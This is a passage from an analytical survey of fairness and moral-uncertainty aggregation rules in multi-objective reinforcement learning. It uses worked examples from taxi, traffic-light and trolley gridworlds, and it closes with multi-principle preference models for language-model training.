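The ESR version can overrule a unanimous preference. If the certain option is (4, 4), both people would rather toss the coin, but an agent with a high enough β refuses. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has defended such refusals on the grounds that people agree to the toss only because they don't know who will lose, whereas the agent knows that someone will.

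Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the theorem's utilities, which represent people's choices between gambles, also measure welfare. Suppose the curve 1 − exp(−x) describes each person's attitude to risks to their own score x. Each would then choose a guaranteed 4 over an even chance of 10 or 0, and Harsanyi's equal-weight sum of utilities would be exactly ELA. A designer can therefore use ELA under ESR and accept all of Harsanyi's premises, provided the people affected are that cautious.

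### Harsanyi's argument against maximin

In 1975, Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of someone who has a tedious, badly paid job in New York and is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking the job means flying there, with a tiny chance of dying in a crash. Maximin ranks choices only by their worst outcome, so under it the person should stay in New York, however small the risk.

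In another of Harsanyi's examples, a society has spare money that it can spend either on teaching a gifted person advanced mathematics or on training that would help a severely disabled person only trivially. Suppose the gifted person now scores 5 and the disabled person scores 1. The mathematics would raise the first score to 15, and the training would raise the second to 1.1. Maximin chooses the training. Soft maximin chooses the mathematics if β is below about 0.68, and SFELLA chooses it too. Harsanyi's objection is therefore strong against maximin, but it applies to soft maximin only when β is high relative to the scale of the scores.

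Rawls had already replied, in 1974, that he didn't intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it odd that a basic moral principle should apply only above a certain scale. Rawls also thought maximin was reasonable only in unusual circumstances, when people have no basis for estimating probabilities, can secure an acceptable minimum, and face alternatives that might be intolerable. He thought this was the situation of people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi replied that such people should consider themselves equally likely to be anyone, which leads them to maximise average utility.

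An agent that controls traffic, by contrast, can estimate the probabilities well and makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a day, so Rawls's argument gives its designer little reason to use maximin.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

These rules all need a way to compare people, but the way differs between rules. The table shows whether each rule's choice can change when the designer records the scores differently.

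| Rule | Add 5 to everyone's scores | Add 5 to one person's scores | Double everyone's scores | Double one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | no | no | no | yes |
| Maximin and leximin | no | yes | no | yes |
| Generalised Gini | no | yes | no | yes |
| Exponential soft maximin | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash welfare | yes | yes | no | no |
| SFELLA | yes | yes | yes | yes |

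To use the sum, the designer has to compare gains and losses, such as whether shortening Ann's wait helps her more than it hurts Ben, but doesn't have to know which of them is better off. Maximin requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Nash welfare needs no common unit, but the designer has to decide what a score of zero means for each person. SFELLA is the most demanding because it needs both a common unit and a meaningful zero.

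Fan and colleagues demonstrated the advantage of Nash welfare in a task in which agents collected gold, gems and swords. When all three had the same value, an agent using a weighted sum tended to neglect the swords. When the value of a sword was raised from 10 to 50, that agent gathered swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected roughly the same mixture in both cases.

### A taxi with two neighbourhoods

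Peng and colleagues give a small example of the trade-off between fairness and the total. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps before it has to recharge. A ride within either neighbourhood takes one step, and so does driving empty from A to B. The taxi can therefore provide three rides in A (3, 0), two in B (0, 2), or one in each (1, 1). Compared with (3, 0), serving both neighbourhoods raises the lower score from 0 to 1 and reduces the total from 3 to 2. Maximin and Nash welfare both select (1, 1), but no weighted sum does.

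SFELLA is less reassuring because its choice depends on how many points a ride is worth. Its formula for gains ranks options by the product of 1 + xᵢ, which is 4 × 1 for (3, 0) and 2 × 2 for (1, 1), so the two options tie when a ride is worth 1 point. The taxi serves both neighbourhoods if a ride is worth more than that, and never leaves A if it is worth less. ELA has a similar cut-off at about 0.48 points per ride. An engineer who changes the units could therefore end service to the residents of B.

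Fan and colleagues studied a larger version in which a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of places. Each pair is a separate objective, passengers are always waiting, and each delivery earns 30 points. They compared a Nash agent with a weighted-sum agent whose weights they chose by searching for the highest Nash score. Averaged over 50 runs, the Nash agent had the highest Nash score and the second-highest total. The weighted-sum agent delivered the most passengers but had the lowest Nash score, because no weights made it serve every pair. The Nash agent made fewer deliveries overall but served places that would otherwise have had none.

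The Nash agent kept a record of past deliveries. When the researchers removed the record but left the learned Q-values unchanged, the agent's Nash score and total both fell. Without a record, an agent can be fair only by following a fixed circuit or by choosing at random. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes a delivery company that picks one of two clients at random for each episode. This is fair on average, but a client who receives nothing in an episode might cancel the contract.

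Fairness of this kind is also hard to compute. Fan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Their proof uses a special case, dividing indivisible items among people, where each state is an item and each action gives it to someone. The guaranteed approximation from Peng and colleagues is practical only when there are few people.

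Learning raises a similar problem. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on *regret*, the total shortfall an agent accumulates while learning. For Nash welfare with n people and episodes of H steps, the bound grows in proportion to n(H/2)ⁿ. With ten-step episodes, each extra person multiplies the bound by at least five. Part of this growth may reflect the scale of Nash welfare, which is a product of n scores and can become very large.

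### Traffic lights

Siddique and colleagues tested the Gini rule at a simulated junction where two-lane roads meet from four directions. Every few seconds, the agent chooses which lanes get a green light. The usual goal is to minimise the total waiting time, but the researchers made each direction's waiting time a separate objective. The direction with the longest wait got 53% of the weight, and the weight halved with each step down to the shortest wait, which got 7%.

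Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard learning algorithms and averaged the results over 50 runs. All three Gini versions had a longer average wait than the originals, but the waits varied less between directions and the Gini score was higher. This is possible only if waits got shorter for some of the worst-served directions and increased by more in total for the others. Siddique and colleagues describe the increase in the average wait as limited. They found the same pattern when traffic volume changed during the day.

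Two further tests gave similar results. In one, the agent managed sea otters and the abalone they eat, and the scores were the densities of the two species. All three Gini versions had a higher minimum density and a lower total than the originals. In the other, 16 computers shared a network. The Gini agents divided the bandwidth more evenly, but with a lower average. Halving the weight at each rank creates a much larger gap between the best-off and worst-off with 16 users than with four. The worst-off computer gets about half the total weight, and the best-off gets about 1/33,000 as much.

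However, the traffic agent's objective measured fairness between roads rather than between drivers. It scored each direction by the combined waiting time of all the cars there. Suppose 20 cars on a main road have each waited 30 seconds, and two cars on a side road have each waited 200 seconds. The totals are 600 and 400 seconds, so the main road counts as worse off, although the drivers on the side road have waited almost seven times as long. The average or longest individual wait in each direction would better identify the worst-off drivers.

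Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for maximin itself. If J₁, …, J_K are the expected totals for K objectives under a policy, they show that

max over policies of min(J₁, …, J_K) = min over weights of max over policies of Σ wₖJₖ

The best possible minimum thus equals the best weighted sum under the least favourable weights. An agent can search for those weights by shifting weight away from objectives with high scores, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the weighted sum.

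The weights alone don't fully determine the policy. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, three actions give (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. The least favourable weights are equal, and under them the first two actions tie at 1.5. An agent that always takes the first leaves one objective with nothing. Choosing randomly between the two gives each objective an average of 1.5 per step, more than the 1 each would get from the third action. Park and colleagues therefore add a bonus for random behaviour. With a bonus coefficient of 0.1, the agent takes each of the two actions 49.8% of the time. In this example, fairness doesn't reduce the total, since the random mixture and the one-sided policy both total 3 per step.

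Park and colleagues tested their method on problems that include traffic lights, and report that it clearly improves the lowest-scoring objective compared with earlier methods. Randomising is less objectionable for traffic lights than in the delivery example, because the lights change so often that a driver who is unlucky in one phase can benefit from the next.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), the newest of these studies, trains one network to produce fair policies for many Gini weights. It reuses the otters and abalone task and adds two others, with five training runs for each method. The new agents had higher Gini scores than three methods that weren't designed for fairness. The best results generally came from an agent that kept a record of past rewards and could choose actions at random.

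One of the paper's examples shows why a record of past rewards helps. Two people have (10, 0) so far, and the agent can add (0, 10) or (5, 5). The score weights the lower value by 0.8 and the higher by 0.2. The future rewards alone score 2 and 5, so an agent without a record chooses (5, 5). The complete totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so an agent with a record chooses (0, 10) and gives the full 10 to the person who has nothing.

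In a task with gold, gems and stones, the agent with both a record and a randomised policy collected more in total than the other fair agents, and less evenly, but still had the highest Gini score. A higher Gini score therefore doesn't always mean a lower total or less inequality. The Gini rule also made a difference without either feature. The simplest new agent was one of the three older methods with the Gini rule in place of the weighted sum, and it had a higher Gini score than that method in all three tasks.

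Siddique, Li and Cao present their method as serving users with different preferences, but a user can choose only how strongly to favour the worst-off, not whom to favour. This is because Gini weights apply to ranks rather than to particular people or species. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) favour whichever species is doing worse, and (0.1, 0.9) gives the same rule because the weights must be sorted into descending order.

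They also prove that some weighted sum can always reach a policy with the best Gini score, but only if the agent may randomise. In the three-step taxi example, a Gini rule with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 selects (1, 1), which no weighted sum selects. Serving A alone 40% of the time and B alone the rest of the time gives an average of (1.2, 1.2). This ties for best under suitable weights, but on any given trip one neighbourhood gets no rides.

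### Whether balancing objectives is fair to people

Smith and colleagues suggest that if each objective represents one person's preferences, balancing the objectives treats people fairly. They also describe maximin as a kind of loss aversion across a society. None of their experiments had objectives that represented people, so they did not test the fairness claim.

It fails when each person has more than one objective. Suppose Ann and Ben both care about health and income. In one outcome, Ann loses 2 points on both and Ben loses nothing. In another, Ann loses 2 points of health and Ben loses 2 points of income. ELA gives both outcomes a total of −12.78, because it adds up the four scores without regard to whose they are. To be fair between people, the agent would first have to combine each person's scores into one measure of welfare and then apply the curve to that measure.

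Where to set the zero point is a more serious problem. Smith and colleagues want an agent to compare its actions with doing nothing, which suggests measuring gains and losses from each person's present position. Suppose Ann's welfare is 100, Ben's is 5, and the agent could move 2 points from Ann to Ben. The changes are −2 and +2, which ELA converts to −6.39 and +0.86. The sum is negative, so the agent leaves things as they are. It would reject any such transfer, however high Ann's welfare was, and so would an agent using SFELLA. If the agent applied either curve to their levels of welfare instead, it would make the transfer.

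Loss aversion measured from the status quo protects what people already have, whereas maximin and prioritarianism favour those who have least. Smith and colleagues' claim holds only if zero represents the same level of welfare, and a unit the same amount of welfare, for everyone.

Nash's theory of bargaining sets each person's zero at what they would get without an agreement. This favours people with good alternatives. If Ann and Ben are dividing 10 points and neither gets anything without an agreement, the Nash solution is 5 each. If Ann could get 4 without an agreement, the solution maximises (a − 4)(10 − a), where a is Ann's share, and gives her 7. The Nash solution may be a good prediction of how two people would bargain, but it is a poor basis for allocating medical care.

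### Gaining from overstated losses

If the agent relies on people to report their own welfare, they may have a reason to misreport it. Suppose Ann and Ben would have welfare scores of (4, 4) under one policy and (6, 1) under another. All the rules choose the first policy if both are honest, but Ann prefers the second. She might subtract the same amount from both her scores to seem worse off than she is, or multiply them to exaggerate how much is at stake. The table shows how much she has to distort her scores to change the choice.

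| Rule | Points she must subtract | Factor she must multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | no amount works | more than 1.5 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2:1 | more than 4 | more than 3 |
| SFELLA | more than 3.7 | no exaggeration works |
| Nash welfare | more than 3.3 | no exaggeration works |
| Exponential soft maximin, β = 1 | more than 3.1 | no exaggeration works |
| Maximin | more than 3 | no exaggeration works |

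People can manipulate the sum by exaggerating the stakes, and maximin by pretending to be badly off. Ann's lie reduces the true total from 8 to 7 and the true minimum from 4 to 1, so under maximin the person the rule is supposed to protect is worse off.

With the exponential rule, a false complaint can greatly increase a person's weight. At β = 1, subtracting 5 points multiplies it by 148. Al-Husaini and Rolf deliberately used the same kind of subtraction to put survival ahead of curiosity. Under the Gini rule, subtracting points can at most move Ann to the bottom rank, so her weight never exceeds the one for the worst-off person.

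Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people can have any preferences over three or more possible outcomes, every rule except dictatorship sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting their preferences. When the aim is to maximise the total and everyone values money at the same rate, the agent can make honest reporting each person's best choice by charging them for the loss their report causes to others. This method doesn't carry over directly to maximin, because the payments work by aligning each person's interest with the total.

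Measuring outcomes directly is usually simpler. Sensors at a junction can record how long each car has waited, so a driver can't get a green light by complaining. But sensors can't measure whether a minute matters as much to a commuter as to an ambulance crew, so someone still has to decide that.

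## Trolley problems: balancing moral theories

Moral theories don't share a quantity that can be measured, as minutes can be when engineers disagree about the value of an ambulance crew's time. A designer who can't decide between utilitarianism and a duty-based theory faces what philosophers call *moral uncertainty*. The designer might give the agent one objective for each theory, and score every option by how good or bad it is according to that theory. The designer also gives each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct.

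### The trolley gridworlds

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests several ways of combining moral theories in small gridworlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for X people. In the classic version, the agent can reach a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it hits one person. The utilitarian score counts everyone the trolley harms, and the duty-based score counts only harm that the agent causes. Diverting the trolley therefore scores −1 on both, while doing nothing scores −X on the utilitarian score and 0 on the duty-based one.

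In the double version, two people are on the side track, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Pull the switch | −2 | −1 |
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |

When X is large, pulling the switch looks like a sensible compromise because it is nearly the best option on the first score and far from the worst on the second.

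Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents with X between 1 and 10 and with many credences, then plotted what each agent did at 300 credences and 300 values of X. They trained each agent only once, and where training was unstable they chose the plot that seemed most representative. The plots show the general pattern well, but the scores give more exact boundaries.

### Theories without a common unit

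The most popular proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness* (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given moral theory. The agent takes a weighted sum of these scores, using its credence in each theory as the weight, and picks the option with the highest total. William MacAskill, who examined the problem in a 2014 thesis, later defended MEC with colleagues. Expected utility is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain, and they argue that the same approach should be standard for uncertainty about morality.

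In the classic trolley problem with X people on the track, pulling the switch prevents X − 1 points of harm on the utilitarian score and adds one point of harm on the other theory's score. An agent with credence c in utilitarianism pulls the switch when c(X − 1) > 1 − c, which simplifies to c > 1/X. With five people on the track, any credence above 20% is enough.

Ecoffet and Lehman then multiplied the duty-based scores by 10. The theory still ranks every option and every gamble in the same order, so it is the same theory in different units. But with five people on the track, the credence needed to pull the switch rises from 20% to 71%.

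Nothing in either theory shows which figure is right. A theory's ranking of gambles fixes the relative sizes of its own scores, but not their unit or zero point. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) think this weakens the analogy between moral uncertainty and doubt about facts. A gambler can measure every possible result in dollars, but utilitarianism and a duty-based theory have no common unit.

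A common scale may still be possible. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers could ask people what an agent should do in specific dilemmas at given credences, and work out the scale from their answers. This would give the designer a usable scale, but people who disagree about the dilemmas would produce different ones.

### Voting by theories

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its units. In their first method, *Nash voting*, they trained a separate program to represent each theory. Each program has the same budget of votes for an episode and spends it for or against actions to get the best result according to its theory. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence of its theory and takes the action with the highest total.

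With only one decision to make, a program gains nothing by saving votes, so it puts them all on its preferred action. In the classic problem, the theory with more than 50% credence determined the agent's action regardless of X. At 49% credence in utilitarianism, the agent would let the trolley hit ten people rather than divert it towards one. In the double problem, it either did nothing or pushed the man, and apart from minor errors it never pulled the switch.

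The fault lies partly in the strategy that the programs learn. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the number of people at risk in the second was unknown, the programs saved some votes if few people were at risk in the first. When the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face, the agent sometimes compromised.

*Variance voting* removes the strategy. Each theory's vote for an action is a rescaled version of its Q-value:

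vote for a = Σ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the theory's credence, μᵢ its average Q-value over the available actions, and σᵢ the typical spread of its Q-values. If the designer multiplies a theory's scores by 10, its spread grows tenfold and the votes stay the same. MacAskill and the philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this kind of normalisation in single decisions, and Ecoffet and Lehman extended it to sequences of actions by averaging the variance over the situations the agent meets.

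The averaging makes a large difference because, if the agent measured the spread separately for each choice between two actions, both theories would always have the same spread, and the one with the higher credence would determine the action whatever the stakes. In a simplified classic problem with a single choice, when the agent averages over X from 1 to 10, the credence needed to pull the switch is 84% for two people, 57% for five and 37% for ten. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents also pulled the switch more readily when more people were at risk.

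But the result now depends on dilemmas the agent isn't facing. If X had ranged from 1 to 100 in training, the credence needed to save ten people would be 86% instead of 37%, because a difference of nine lives would be small compared with the other cases. Someone choosing training scenarios for variety could shift the balance between moral theories without noticing.

An action that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the duty-based theory. This widens the utilitarian spread far more than the duty-based one, so in the simplified problem the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from 37% to 78%. Their agents also chose inaction more often once doomsday was available. The designer could delete dominated actions before measuring the spread, but doomsday would no longer be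 dominated, and would have to be kept, if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it.

Learning separate Q-values causes another problem when a plan has several steps. In another gridworld, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Standard Q-learning estimates each theory's future score as if the agent would follow that theory alone when choosing its next action. The utilitarian estimate for lying is then too high, because it assumes the agent will go on to push the man. The agent often lied and then didn't push him, breaking a duty without saving anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by basing each estimate on the action the agent would actually take next.

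### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use Nash's product with credences as exponents, so the agent maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^C₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^C₂ × …

where uᵢ is the expected score of the chosen option according to theory i and dᵢ is the score if the parties fail to agree. Changing a theory's unit or zero point has no effect on the choice.

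If failure to agree gives each theory the worst score available, the solution with only two options is a lottery in which the option each theory ranks highest has a probability equal to the credence in that theory. In the classic trolley problem, an agent with 20% credence in utilitarianism would pull the switch 20% of the time, whether it could save two people or ten. With three options, the solution can be a compromise. In the double problem with ten people on the track, the agent pulls the switch for certain when its credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 89%.

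The designer has to choose the disagreement point, because no fact determines what would happen if two moral theories failed to agree. Doing nothing, which seems a natural choice, would rule out any act that some theory ranks below doing nothing, however low the credence in that theory, because a bargain must leave every party at least as well off as disagreement would.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also found that the answer depends on how one divides up decisions. In their example, an agent has to kill one person or let two die, and also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. A utilitarian theory puts far more weight on the donation, and common-sense morality puts far more on not killing. If the agent has equal credence in the two theories, bargaining over each choice separately produces two coin tosses, which score 0 on average for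 both theories. Bargaining over the two choices together leads the agent to let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 for both.

They consider this a serious defect and tentatively prefer a version of MEC that normalises the theories' scores. The defect would be worse for a learning agent than for a philanthropist, because a learning agent takes many small actions and any way of dividing them into decisions would be somewhat arbitrary.

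### Applying a loss-averse curve

A loss-averse agent can also take credences into account, by applying its curve to each theory's score and then weighting by credence. Suppose the credences are 0.9 for utilitarianism and 0.1 for a duty-based theory. An act scores +4 on the first and −5 on the second, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. The expected value is

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1

so an MEC agent acts. The SFELLA score is

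0.9 × ln 5 + 0.1 × (1 − exp(5)) = 1.4 − 14.7 = −13.3

so a SFELLA agent refuses. If the designer halves the second theory's unit, −5 becomes −2.5, the SFELLA score becomes +0.33, and the agent acts. MEC recommends the act either way.

The utilitarian score hardly matters here. Even if the act scored a million instead of 4, SFELLA would still give −2.3 in the original units. Lowering the credence in the duty-based theory also makes little difference. The table shows how large a loss under that theory must be to rule out an act that scores +4 under utilitarianism.

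| Credence in the duty-based theory | Loss needed under MEC | Loss needed under SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 396 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 3,996 | 7.4 |
| One in a million | about 4 million | 14.3 |

Each time the credence falls by a factor of ten, the loss must grow about tenfold under MEC but only by about 2.3 points under SFELLA. With an exponential curve, the theory that assigns the largest loss therefore determines the choice, almost regardless of how likely that theory is to be true. Maximin does not use credences at all.

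A theory without prohibitions can also be the dominant one. In the double trolley problem with ten people on the track, utilitarianism assigns the largest loss, −10 for doing nothing. The table shows the credences in utilitarianism at which the agent pulls the switch under each rule. The variance voting results assume a single choice and average over X from 1 to 10. The bargaining results use each theory's worst score as the disagreement point.

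| Rule | Original scores | Duty-based scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | 11% to 75% | 56% to 97% |
| Nash voting | never | never |
| Variance voting | 14% to 80% | 14% to 80% |
| Bargaining | 25% to 89% | 25% to 89% |
| SFELLA | 0.008% to 92% | 50% to almost 100% |

With the original scores, a SFELLA agent would pull the switch even if the designer were 99.9% sure that doing so was wrong. This is partly due to the choice of zero point. In the classic problem with ten people, measuring from doing nothing, as Smith and colleagues wanted, turns the utilitarian loss of 10 for inaction into a gain of 9 for pulling the switch. The credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to pull the switch then rises from 0.008% to 43%, though the ranking of the options under each theory is unchanged.

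Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a related worry about MEC, called *fanaticism*. They imagine someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. SFELLA resists this argument if the benefit to insects counts as a gain. At a credence of one in a million, a gain of 100 billion points contributes 100,000 to the MEC total but only 0.000025 to the SFELLA total. If the same theory instead assigned a loss of 20 points, it would contribute −485 to the SFELLA total. SFELLA therefore makes the agent much less sensitive to huge, improbable gains but far more sensitive to improbable losses.

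### Capping and normalising the scores

A designer could reduce the problem by capping each theory's loss. In the example with scores of +4 and −5, the agent acts if the cap is −2 and refuses if it is −3. But the cap is in the theory's own arbitrary units, so the designer would only be replacing one unexplained number with another.

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, cap influence more directly. Their traffic-light agent learns separate Q-values for aims such as fewer stops or shorter waits. A softmax function turns each aim's Q-values for the available actions into shares that add up to 1, and the agent weights these shares by drivers' votes. An aim's votes therefore limit its influence, however large its Q-values are. The shares still depend on the units of the Q-values. Two actions that are 1 point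 apart get shares of 73% and 27%, but if the same difference counts as 10 points, the higher-scoring one gets more than 99.99%.

Normalising the scores before applying the curve works better. If the act in the example scores +1 for utilitarianism and −1 for the duty-based theory, SFELLA requires a credence in utilitarianism above 71% to choose the act, while MEC requires only 50%. Requiring more confidence for an act that might be seriously wrong is a reasonable form of caution. If the normalised scores are +3 and −3 instead, SFELLA's threshold rises to 93%. The designer still has to choose how cautious the agent should be, but can do so openly instead of letting the units determine it.

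If a designer normalises each decision separately, a trivial complaint gets the same weight as a serious one. Normalising over many decisions avoids this, but then other scenarios and dominated options can affect the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options on the Pareto front. In their example, a grant-maker is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all species and one that counts only humans. The applications are for cash transfers to the poor, which score (10, 10), vegan leaflets (20, 0), and eradicating a disease (15, 9). With equal credence in each theory, variance normalisation selects the disease programme. A fourth application, to inject rats with random chemicals to study migraines, scores (−50, 0). Including it changes the choice to cash transfers. Measuring the spread on the Pareto front leaves out the rat experiments, so the disease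 programme is selected again.

### Absolute prohibitions

Some duty-based theories hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the benefits. A finite loss such as −5 can't express this, because under MEC a large enough benefit would outweigh it. A loss of minus infinity is too strong, because MEC would then forbid the act given any credence above zero in such a theory.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) expresses the prohibition more naturally if the designer ranks the duty-based score first and sets its threshold at 0. In the double trolley problem, the agent then does nothing, whatever the value of X. TLO doesn't require the scores to share a unit, and with the threshold at 0, the unit of the duty-based score doesn't matter either.

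TLO ignores credence, so a theory with 10% credence would overrule one with 90%. The designer could require a theory to have at least 10% credence before enforcing its prohibitions, but then splitting a theory with 10% credence into two versions with 5% each would remove a prohibition on which both versions agreed. Weighting theories by credence avoids this problem, because two identical theories with 5% each together count exactly as much as one with 10%.

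Risk is another problem. If the threshold is 0, the agent can't accept even a tiny chance of doing something forbidden, so it may freeze like the agent holding two bottles. If killing someone scores −5 and the threshold is −0.1, the agent may take up to a 2% risk of killing someone. Few people who believe in such prohibitions would accept that as a general rule.

TLO is therefore good at representing what a prohibition requires, but poor at representing doubt about whether the prohibition is valid. It makes most sense when the designer has settled that question, for instance because the law forbids the act.

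### When some theory condemns every act

A designer who includes many theories to be thorough makes a veto more likely. Suppose a theory with 90% credence scores an act at +4, and the remaining 10% is split evenly among 20 minor theories. If just one of these scores the act below about −5.7 and the rest are neutral, SFELLA ranks doing nothing above the act. If every available act is that bad according to at least one minor theory, the agent never acts.

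Doing nothing seems safe here only because it is the baseline for the scores. According to utilitarianism, letting the trolley hit ten people is much worse than diverting it. If the designer scores omissions as losses too, there may be no option that is acceptable under every theory, and the agent has to choose the least bad one. This prevents paralysis, but with an exponential curve, the theory with the largest numbers again determines the choice.

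Looking for an option that several theories can accept is more promising than giving each one a veto. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one on which it is wrong to create people at all. If she splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above splitting the money, although neither ranks them first, so she should buy the nets.

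Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that each theory should control a share of a donor's money equal to the donor's credence in it. They accept that this rule can't settle a choice between pushing a man and leaving him alone, and that it can be wasteful, as with the two programmes. They propose a bargaining method, which they say avoids comparisons between theories and removes the problem of fanaticism.

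### How much caution is justified

The reasons for protecting the worst-off person don't apply to the worst-off theory, so caution between theories needs a different defence from caution between people. A city that leaves one neighbourhood without a supermarket harms the residents. But if an agent acts against a theory that turns out to be false, the low score on that theory harms nobody.

The usual examples in favour of caution don't require a loss-averse curve either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Abstaining seems wise, and MEC recommends it on any scale where cannibalism is much worse than missing a preferred meal. They also find it arguably appropriate for someone almost certain of consequentialism to balk at killing one person for a slightly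 greater good. MEC can explain this too, if killing is grave enough under the theory that forbids it.

Expected value can favour a compromise that no theory ranks first. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are flooding. Blocking one shaft saves everything inside it and drowns everything in the other, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the giraffes scores 10 on both theories, saving the canaries scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second, and blocking neither shaft scores 18 and 9. (Their table gives 16 and 8 for the last option, which doesn't match the numbers of survivors.) With equal credences, MEC favours blocking neither shaft. Maximin favours saving the giraffes,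 which scores one point more than blocking neither on the second theory but eight points fewer on the first.

A curve is useful when the credences themselves are doubtful. Designers may be overconfident about the theory they grew up with, and different designers will favour different theories. Requiring 71% credence instead of 50% before an agent does something that might be seriously wrong gives some protection against this, particularly if the act is irreversible and waiting does little harm. The argument is much weaker when waiting also lets people die, as in the trolley problem.

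Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a subtler objection to such caution. The bargaining method is concave in each theory's average score, so it is averse to moral risk but not to ordinary risk. If a donor is torn equally between two charities and each theory values donations at a constant rate, the method ranks splitting the money and tossing a coin for all of it equally. People who are drawn to splitting the money usually don't want to toss the coin. Smith and colleagues' agents would also rank the two plans equally, because they in effect follow SER. An ESR agent would favour splitting, but it might also refuse a gamble that every theory recommends.

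### Learning people's value systems

All these methods need someone to supply the scores. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn the scores from people's choices and demonstrations. Their method learns a reward for each value and, for each person, a set of weights for how much they care about each value. They test it on simulated firefighting and on choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

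A second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to whole societies. People compare pairs of behaviours, both overall and on each value separately. The algorithm then sorts people into groups with similar priorities and learns one policy for each group. Earlier work on aggregating value systems looked for a single compromise for everyone. Separate policies avoid that compromise when a system can treat users differently, as a navigation app can, but not in the trolley problem, where the agent has to choose one action on behalf of everyone.

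Learning from comparisons doesn't remove the problem of units, because the algorithm predicts the same choices if it halves the reward for safety and doubles its weight. The weights are comparable between people only if everyone shares the same scale for each value, and the second paper assumes a near-consensus on what the values mean. That may be realistic for doctors who weigh a patient's comfort against the length of treatment, but utilitarians and their opponents disagree about what makes an act harmful.

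A learned weight is also different from a credence. Someone who gives animal welfare 10% of the weight cares about it a little, whereas someone with 10% credence in a theory of animal rights thinks that animals probably have no such rights, but that eating them may be a grave wrong if they do. Both papers also assume that each person adds up their values with fixed weights, which can't represent someone who would refuse to lie whatever the benefit.

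## Language models trained on several principles or several groups

Developers of language models already learn scores from people's comparisons, and on a large scale. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *preference model*, also called a reward model, learns to predict their picks. It gives every answer a score r, and the usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

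P = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the preference model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 88%. The language model then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

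### Thirteen principles and seven rules

A single preference model must combine accuracy, kindness, brevity and every other quality into one score. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate preference model for each principle. The paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than human annotators, compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time.

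Williams then tried seven rules for combining the scores: a weighted sum with weights fitted to human choices, the lowest score, a "soft max-min", the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores, a low quantile, the median, and the geometric mean (Nash welfare).

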